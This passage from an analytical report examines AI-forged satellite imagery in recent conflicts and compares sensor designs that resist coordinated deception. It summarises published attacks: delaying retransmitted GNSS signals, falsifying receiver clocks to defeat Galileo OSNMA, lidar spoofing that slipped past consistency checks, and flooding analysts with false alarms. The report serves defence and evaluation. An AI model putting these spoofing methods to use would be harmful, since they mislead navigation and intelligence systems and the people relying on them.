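Other satellite forgeries were fairly easy to expose. DW found a visible watermark from Google's Gemini on a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar, and the smoke did not look the way it would from orbit. Another false picture of fires in Qatar came from an account impersonating the Chinese satellite intelligence company MizarVision. The smoke plumes in the picture were all at nearly the same stage, and the real company had already said that it had no account on X. Chopra describes a fake image, with gibberish coordinates,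 of an air strike on a painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. The news agency AFP detected Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, in that image.

Genuine images exposed several other forgeries. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) recounts how, during the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the analyst Damien Symon compared an image of supposed damage at India's Adampur airbase with recent pictures and found that it was doctored. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger were fake. PolitiFact checked a video of the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* sinking and found that the lines on the ship did not match those in real photographs.

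None of these accounts describes a forged satellite image, video, radio recording and document that all supported one story. The closest case is from Ukraine, where the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported on 15 June 2026 that videos of Russian soldiers raising flags on the edges of Kostyantynivka were probably AI-generated. ComplexDiscovery notes that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have captured ground matching the videos, while Ukrainian commanders gave a different account. The ministry could issue its claim with almost no effort, so the case shows coordination between two sources but not an ability to forge several kinds of technical evidence.

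The known forgeries are only those that somebody caught, so someone may have used a matching set without being detected. But if convincing sets were already cheap and useful, some failed attempts would probably have come to light.

### How well people and software spot the results

How well people recognise AI-generated images varies widely. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to classify deliberately difficult images, and they were right only 54 per cent of the time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76 per cent of AI-generated images and 74 per cent of real photographs. Before the researchers excluded some participants, accuracy on individual AI-generated images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. These averages overstate how well human inspection protects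 against forgery, because a forger can generate many images and use only the most convincing.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found, in a 2024 experiment, that a 30-minute lesson made US government intelligence analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. All three studies used ordinary pictures, mainly of people. Most viewers know much less about how a refinery fire should look from orbit than about how a person should look.

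Detection software is more accurate when it has been trained on images from the same generator. Arndt, Dias and colleagues trained five detectors on satellite images and tested them under three conditions. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Familiar generators | New generators | New generators and new sources of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
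| AIDE | 99 | 89 | 81 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 | 85 | 82 |
| Co-SPY | 95 | 86 | 69 |
| SimLBR | 94 | 85 | 79 |
| UnivFD | 65 | 63 | 70 |

The test in the last column is probably closest to wartime conditions, when an analyst may not know which generator a forger used or which satellite took the genuine images. DINOv3-sup caught 72 per cent of fakes in that test and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of real images. If one image in a hundred is fake, about one in eleven of its alarms would be correct.

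A matching set gives the detector more chances to catch a fake. If its errors were independent, it would miss both of two fake images only 8 per cent of the time. But a forger would probably make both with the same generator, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the other. Checking two images also raises the chance of a false alarm on a genuine pair to about 14 per cent.

Detectors are also becoming cheaper to build. *SSAFE* (2026) describes one trained on only 10,000 images, compared with 50,000 to 288,000 for the alternatives tested. It correctly recognised 98.3 per cent of real photographs and did well on images from recent generators. For satellite images, *TerraDiT* (2026) presents a generator and also reports training a separate detector for each of several models. The detector for the widely used generator SDXL scored between 93 and 99 out of 100 on a measure that reflects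 both missed fakes and false alarms. A defender who can obtain a generator can therefore train a detector for it at modest cost, but has to do so again when forgers switch to a new one.

Cheap detection tools can also mislead. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026, a social media user published coloured "heatmaps" and chatbot answers as evidence that genuine photographs were fake. Tech Policy Press reports that others then cited them as proof. Sowing doubt requires less consistency than creating a false belief, because one contradictory item may be enough to make an analyst distrust a genuine photograph, whereas persuading the analyst to accept the phantom battalion takes several items that agree.

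### Which channels a forger can reach

False evidence is easiest to insert through open sources. A forger can create an account in minutes, and the false MizarVision account used a real company's reputation by copying its logo. If an automated system takes in social media posts and videos, a forger can use generative AI to supply both.

Forged images have also appeared in edited news outlets. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge in *Fact check* that AI-generated pictures from the news agency SalamPix fooled several international news organisations, including their own employer, DW. The Decoder names *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* among the German outlets that published AI-generated images from an Iranian agency network. If all the pictures came through one agency, this was another case of circular reporting.

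A map or image supplier already has direct access to its customers and does not need AI to mislead them, though AI could make its alterations harder to see. Strick describes a military site near St Petersburg that is hidden under copied squares of forest on the Russian service Yandex Maps, while other companies' images show the buildings. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial image of a Dutch airbase in which trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area.

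Getting false images into a government's satellite system is much harder. In NPR's report on the Google Earth tool, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat said satellite images have been a "safe bet" for checking events because companies or institutions usually control them and a camera in orbit is hard to imitate. Korda doubts that false satellite images alone are likely to influence targeting, and worries more about panic and public opinion. An agency that receives pictures directly from its own satellite can ignore a forgery on social media or order a new picture of the site.

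Radio falls somewhere between the two. To deceive an agency's receivers, an adversary has to transmit from a believable place at a believable time, so posting a recording online isn't enough. AI-generated voices might replace many of the operators who imitated an army group for Operation Fortitude, but the adversary would still need the transmitters.

Generative AI also makes breaking into an image archive more useful, though no easier. In the past, an intruder who gained control of an archive still had to produce convincing pictures before the agency noticed. With generative AI, the same intruder could alter many images quickly.

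Restrictions on genuine images help forgers too. During the war with Iran, Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. That gave a false image ten more days to circulate before anyone could check it against the company's images. The delay would have affected government analysts with their own satellites much less.

Agreement between sources should now count for less when a forger can easily plant false material in them. As in the earlier calculation with three matching reports, even a small rise in the chance of coordinated deception can greatly weaken the conclusion. Nobody has measured how much generative AI has changed that chance, but it has probably risen most for combinations of posts, videos and leaked documents, and least for combinations that include an agency's own radar.

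### A trial of matching forgeries

A controlled trial could measure how much work AI saves forgers. Researchers would randomly assign teams of equal skill to use generative AI or work without it, and ask each team to forge one, two or four kinds of evidence for the same invented event. Analysts would judge the forged sets alongside genuine ones, without knowing which were which. The teams would revise their forgeries until at least half of a fresh group of analysts accepted them as genuine. The researchers would run the trial on a closed network and use invented military units, so the forgeries could not mislead anyone outside.

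The main result would be the number of hours each team needed, including failed attempts. If AI reduced the time for a single image from ten hours to one, but the time for a four-part set only from 60 hours to 30, making the items agree would take most of the remaining time. If the time for the full set also fell to a tenth, AI would have sped up the production of matching evidence as much as that of single images. The researchers should also record how long the analysts took and how many genuine sets they rejected, because a defence that discards most true evidence would help a deceiver.

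A second team should try to insert the finished sets into a copy of an agency's system through social media, a news agency, a commercial image supplier and a simulated satellite link. The hours the team spends on each channel would measure how much work it takes to get in. An agency could use those figures to decide which matching reports to treat as independent evidence and which to treat as the possible work of one forger.

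## Which sensor designs hold up against coordinated deception?

Some channels are much harder to falsify than others, so a designer can choose sources that resist falsification as well as add more of them. The important questions about each design are what a deceiver must control to defeat it, whether anyone has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works, and what it costs.

### Sensors based on different physics

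By the theorem on honest sensors, even a deceiver who knows the whole system must control at least half of the sensors that respond to the disputed fact to prevent recovery of the truth. Tolerating one more false source requires two more such sensors, which is expensive if they are satellites.

One trick is less likely to fool several sensors if they rely on different physics. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, describes an inexpensive defense of this kind. A loud tone at the right pitch can shake a drone's motion sensor and make it report false movement, so some flight controllers carry several motion sensors that resonate at different pitches. One tone should then not disturb them all. This helps only against sound, and electromagnetic interference entering through shared wiring could still affect every sensor.

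Cameras, lidar and radar all respond to an object's shape and surface, so one foil-wrapped object could fool all three. A ground-vibration sensor might help an agency tell real tanks from inflatable ones more than another camera would, because a dummy would need a real tank's weight to produce the same vibration. But the sensor would have to be close to the site, and it wouldn't show which headquarters the tanks report to.

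### Hidden sensors and unpredictable tasking

A deceiver can prepare false evidence only for sensors they know about or suspect. This makes a hidden sensor useful, but each time an agency acts on what the sensor reveals, the deceiver may work out that it exists. Because the protection depends on secrecy, it would fail a test against an attacker who knows about the sensor.

Unpredictable tasking keeps some of its value even when the deceiver knows about it. Suppose a site looks wrong 20 per cent of the time, for example while crews repair the dummies. If the deceiver knows when each satellite will pass, the crews can finish beforehand. If the agency instead looks at five random moments, it has a 67 per cent chance of seeing the site look wrong at least once, and ten looks raise the chance to 89 per cent. The deceiver then has to make the site look right all day, which takes more people and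 materials.

A satellite cannot leave its orbit, so random timing requires several satellites, aircraft or drones, and every random look uses sensor time that could have gone to another target. Random timing also does nothing against a dummy that always looks real. No published trial appears to compare predictable and unpredictable tasking against people who are trying to deceive the sensor.

### Sensors that vary their own signal

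A radar or lidar sends out a signal and measures the echo. If the signal is always the same, a spoofer can learn it. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, some attacks on car radar work by observing the radar's timing and frequency pattern and predicting its next transmissions. A defence called an active challenge varies the signal at random and rejects any echo that does not match. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable form, and some radars vary their frequency.

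If a radar chooses at random among 16 patterns, a spoofer who has to guess will match ten in a row about once in a trillion attempts. A spoofer who receives each pulse and repeats it does not have to guess, but repeating takes time. A delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the false object appear 15 metres farther away than the spoofing device. The spoofer can therefore create a false object behind the device but not in front of it.

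These defences have had mixed results against determined attackers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite successful attacks on newer lidars, and note that each defence protects only one type of sensor. The defences usually require new hardware, and they can't work on a camera that only receives light, because it has no signal to vary. A random signal also gives no protection against a physical decoy, because a metal dummy returns a genuine echo.

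An agency can similarly challenge a human source by asking about something it has already confirmed elsewhere. A source controlled by an adversary may still pass, because deceivers often supply true information to build trust.

### Authenticated navigation signals

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, now lets receivers check whether a navigation message is authentic. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a short code to the message, which the system computes from the data and a secret key. The satellites broadcast the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the code. Once the key is public, anyone can compute valid codes for old messages, so the receiver must also reject messages that are out of date. It does this by testing whether

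|receiver's clock − time in the signal| < B,

where B is typically 15 to 30 seconds.

The European Commission declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), it is free to use, many receivers need only new software, and Europe has required it since December 2025 in smart tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours. Receivers in ESA's outdoor tests in Norway distinguished authentic messages from altered ones. By July 2026, manufacturers were building OSNMA into commercial products, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). OSNMA does not yet cover GPS messages, but *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) lists this as a planned extension.

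OSNMA authenticates the message, but a receiver also uses the signal's arrival time to calculate its position. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues exploited this with equipment that cost less than $1,500. They received genuine signals and retransmitted them, delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount to make the satellite seem farther away. By choosing the delays, they moved a receiver's calculated position by almost 4,000 kilometres without changing any message. The two receivers they tested did not check authentication codes, but the codes would still have been valid. The attack added less than 24 milliseconds of delay, far below the limit of 15 to 30 seconds.

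Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested receivers that do check the codes. The age test compares the satellite signal with the receiver's own clock, and the researchers falsified both. One commercial receiver, which took its time from a public internet server, rejected old signals at first but accepted one that was 150 seconds old after the researchers changed its clock to match. Another accepted a signal more than two days old. The researchers could also forge signals for a location of their choice, though only for times in the past. Their forgeries worked reliably up to four metres away, and stronger equipment could extend that range.

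Blocking the clock attack should be fairly easy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend secure time servers, access controls on the commands that set the clock, and rejection of implausible backward jumps. Delayed genuine signals are harder to counter. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will encrypt part of another signal so that receivers can authenticate the distance measurement as well. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal tests began on 3 December 2025 and that encryption on nearly all the satellites is due in 2026. The encryption should make the delay attack harder, because Motallebighomi and colleagues used publicly known codes to separate the satellites' signals.

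For ship tracking, authentication would help honest crews whose receivers are being spoofed, but it would not help against a crew that enters a false position in its AIS broadcast.

### Signed images

A digital signature can show who issued an image and whether anyone has altered it since. A camera or satellite ground station computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. If someone changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. The open standard C2PA also allows editing software to add its own signed record of each edit.

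To forge a signed image, a deceiver must steal the key, take over the signing device or stage the scene in front of the camera. A signature could expose an account that impersonates a satellite company, like the false MizarVision account during the war with Iran, but not a supplier that alters an image before signing it. A photograph of dummy tanks would also carry a valid signature.

A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine images are signed. Suppose that 5 per cent of genuine social media images carry a signature and that forgers cannot produce any. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If an agency's own satellites sign 95 per cent of their images, a missing signature multiplies the odds by 20. Signatures are therefore most useful inside an agency's own system, where intruders might alter an archive. Signatures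 take little computation, but the agency has to protect its keys and be able to replace stolen ones. No published trial has settled how well signatures protect a fused intelligence system against an adversary who knows about them.

### Consistency checks and the attacks that passed them

Checks between sensors are attractive because they often need only new software, but a defence that stops the first attacks it is tested against may fail against a different one. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced CARLO, a lidar defence which looks for laser points that seem to pass through a solid object. It cut the success rate of one attack from over 95 per cent to below 5. The paper also tested an attacker who knew about CARLO and tried to avoid detection by shrinking the phantom object's outline, but this failed. A year later, Hallyburton and colleagues placed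 false points in line with a real car, and these nearly always passed CARLO.

*Shadow-Catcher* relies on the fact that a solid object blocks a lidar's laser pulses and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) found shadows behind 98 per cent of 607 objects in recorded street scenes, and their software identified abnormal shadows with more than 94 per cent accuracy. They claimed protection only to about 10 metres, because a lidar records fewer points at greater distances and an attacker who can control 200 of them could imitate a real shadow.

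Hallyburton and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher with four models that fuse camera and lidar data. It missed between 58 and 91 per cent of their successful attacks and wrongly rejected between 64 and 97 per cent of genuine objects. With the model where it missed the fewest attacks, it rejected almost every genuine object. Many of the false points were probably more than 10 metres away, so the result does not contradict the original claim about nearby objects, but a car on a fast road needs to detect objects much farther away than that.

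To beat a consistency check, a deceiver must either falsify everything the check compares or, more easily, lie only about something it does not compare. Designers of intelligence systems should therefore have outside teams attack each check, and repeat the attacks whenever someone thinks of a new kind of deception.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. The best-known example for models with several inputs is MMCert, which Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested on recognising emotions from video and sound and on finding the road in camera and depth images.

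MMCert runs the model many times, each time on a small random sample of every input, and chooses the most common answer. Suppose an attacker may change up to r₁ elements of the first input, such as video frames, and up to r₂ of the second. Let O be the probability that a random sample contains none of the changed elements. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − O),

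where p_A is a lower bound on how often the model gives the winning answer and p_B is an upper bound on how often it gives the runner-up. The attacker may know the whole model, choose which elements to change and set them to any value. The bounds come from random sampling, and in the tests they held with at least 99.9 per cent confidence. The guarantee is that the answer will stay the same, which is useful only if it was right to begin with.

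Each emotion clip had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio elements. When the attacker could change eight of each, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40 per cent of clips, while an older method designed for one input guaranteed none. With ten of each, MMCert guaranteed none either. With the settings used, O is about 0.61 for eight changes and the required gap is 0.78. For ten changes the required gap is 0.93, which 100 samples cannot prove even if they all give the same answer. For twelve changes the gap would have to exceed one, which is impossible however many samples the system takes.

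MMCert covers changes to both inputs at once, but only small ones, such as changes to eight audio elements, about one ten-thousandth of a recording. A deceiver who supplies a false intercept controls the whole recording, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also needs special training and 100 runs of the model for each answer, which could take a lot of compute for a large model.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified models that combine a camera and a lidar against a different kind of change, in which the car ahead turns or moves within set limits. In simulation, it guaranteed detection in every test with a turning car, about 25 percentage points more than with a single sensor. This is good evidence that fusion helps detect a real car from an unusual view, but the proof does not cover phantom cars.

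Newer research extends the proofs to other combinations of inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a single guarantee covering limited changes to both an image and its accompanying text, and tests it on a filter for unsafe content. Certifying a whole system that fuses inputs and then writes an answer remains difficult, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). For an intelligence agency, these defences are probably most useful against small adversarial perturbations in otherwise genuine files.

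### Separate models that keep disagreements visible

An agency can also have a separate model analyze each source, combine the findings afterward and show analysts every finding next to the combined result. A single false source then produces a visible conflict if the other sources measure the same fact. To prevent that conflict, the deceiver has to falsify those sources too or find an error that the models share.

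Khan and colleagues point out that late fusion remains vulnerable to an attacker who deceives several sensors separately. Running several models also takes more computing power and analyst time. Resolving disagreements, rather than just showing them, still requires both a majority of honest sources and a rule such as the median.

### The false-alarm problem

Visible disagreements are useful only if somebody has time to investigate them. Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks a day and one of them is a real deception. A check catches a deception 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest tracks:

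false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
real alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
share of alarms that are real = 0.9/100.9 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the analysts need about 25 hours a day to investigate them all. If they can investigate only 20 alarms and choose them at random, they have about an 18 per cent chance of finding the deception. They may also start to dismiss alarms, since more than 99 in 100 are false.

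A better threshold alone is unlikely to solve this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000 with no loss of detection. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about one false alarm a day would pass both checks, and 45 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. But if a tenth of the false alarms came from a cause that affects both checks, such as a badly aligned camera, about 11 would remain each day and 7 per cent of alarms would be real.

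The agency can also limit the check to tracks that could change a decision. If there are 200 of these, the check produces two false alarms a day, and about 31 per cent of alarms are real if the deception is among the 200. The deception often will be among them, because a deceiver usually wants to influence a decision. This would miss a slow deception that matters only later, so the agency should still check a random sample of the other tracks.

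### What to do when sources disagree

If a conflict remains after someone has ruled out a fault, the system should report which fact is in dispute and which sources are relevant to it, then request new evidence, preferably from a source the deceiver would find hard to control. For the armoured unit, that might be a drone flight at an unannounced time. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a car estimate each sensor's current reliability and fall back on the better one if the other degrades badly. They have not tested this against an attacker who makes the honest sensor look unreliable.

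Sometimes a system should decline to answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests this by taking a visual, a sound and a text about the same subject and replacing one or more of them with material about something else. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that a model should decline in about 98 per cent of cases. When one original remained, the figure was no more than 4 per cent, because that input usually contained enough to answer the question. However, the replacements were random, so two false inputs would rarely agree with each other. A coordinated deceiver would make them agree, and the remaining original would then appear to be wrong.

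A deceiver can easily disable a system that stops whenever its sources disagree. If every conflict suspends a decision for six hours, four well-timed false reports a day are enough to keep it suspended. Hau and colleagues considered a related attack, in which false laser points in a real object's shadow make the software reject the object. Shadow-Catcher withstood the version of this attack that they designed, but later tests by Hallyburton and colleagues showed that it could reject real objects without any such attack.

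A deceiver can also cause extra disagreements between sensors to hide the one that matters. In the earlier example, analysts who investigated 20 alarms at random had an 18 per cent chance of finding the real deception. If the deceiver causes another 300 alarms, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent.

An agency can reduce both risks by giving sources that are harder to falsify more power to stop a decision. A conflicting social media post might trigger a request for a new image, while only a conflict with the agency's own radar would suspend the decision. The agency should set a time limit for each suspension and decide beforehand what happens when it expires. Before a strike, the safer default is usually to wait, even though the deceiver may have wanted the delay. For a warning of attack, it may be safer to issue the warning and say that the sources conflict. The agency should not automatically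 reduce trust in a source that causes many conflicts, since it may be the only one that has not been falsified.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "proved" means that a mathematical guarantee exists under the stated conditions, "tested" means that researchers have tried the design against attacks, whether or not it withstood them, and "argued" means that the case for the design relies on reasoning alone.

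| Design | Single-source deception | Coordinated deception |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors based on different physics | Proved: the truth is recoverable if at least three sensors can each settle the disputed fact | Proved: still recoverable while fewer than half of those sensors are false |
| Hidden sensors | Argued: effective until the deceiver learns of them | Argued: can expose a lie that fools every known sensor |
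| Unpredictable tasking | Argued: catches lapses in a deception | Argued: forces the deceiver to keep every channel consistent all the time |
| Active challenge | Tested: stops simple spoofing, but stronger attacks have beaten some newer lidars | Argued: no protection against a solid decoy |
| OSNMA | Tested: detects altered messages; argued: cannot detect genuine signals with small added delays | Tested: failed when attackers falsified both the signal and the receiver's clock |
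| Signed images | Argued: expose later changes, but not staged scenes | Argued: protect only the signed channels |
| Consistency checks | Tested: stopped early attacks, but later ones passed | Tested: objects that fooled several sensors at once passed redundancy checks |
| Certified defences | Proved: only for changes within a stated limit | Proved: covers limited changes to all inputs, but not wholly false ones |
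| Separate models with visible disagreement | Argued: reveal a conflict if an honest source measures the disputed fact | Argued: reveal nothing if every relevant source tells the same lie |
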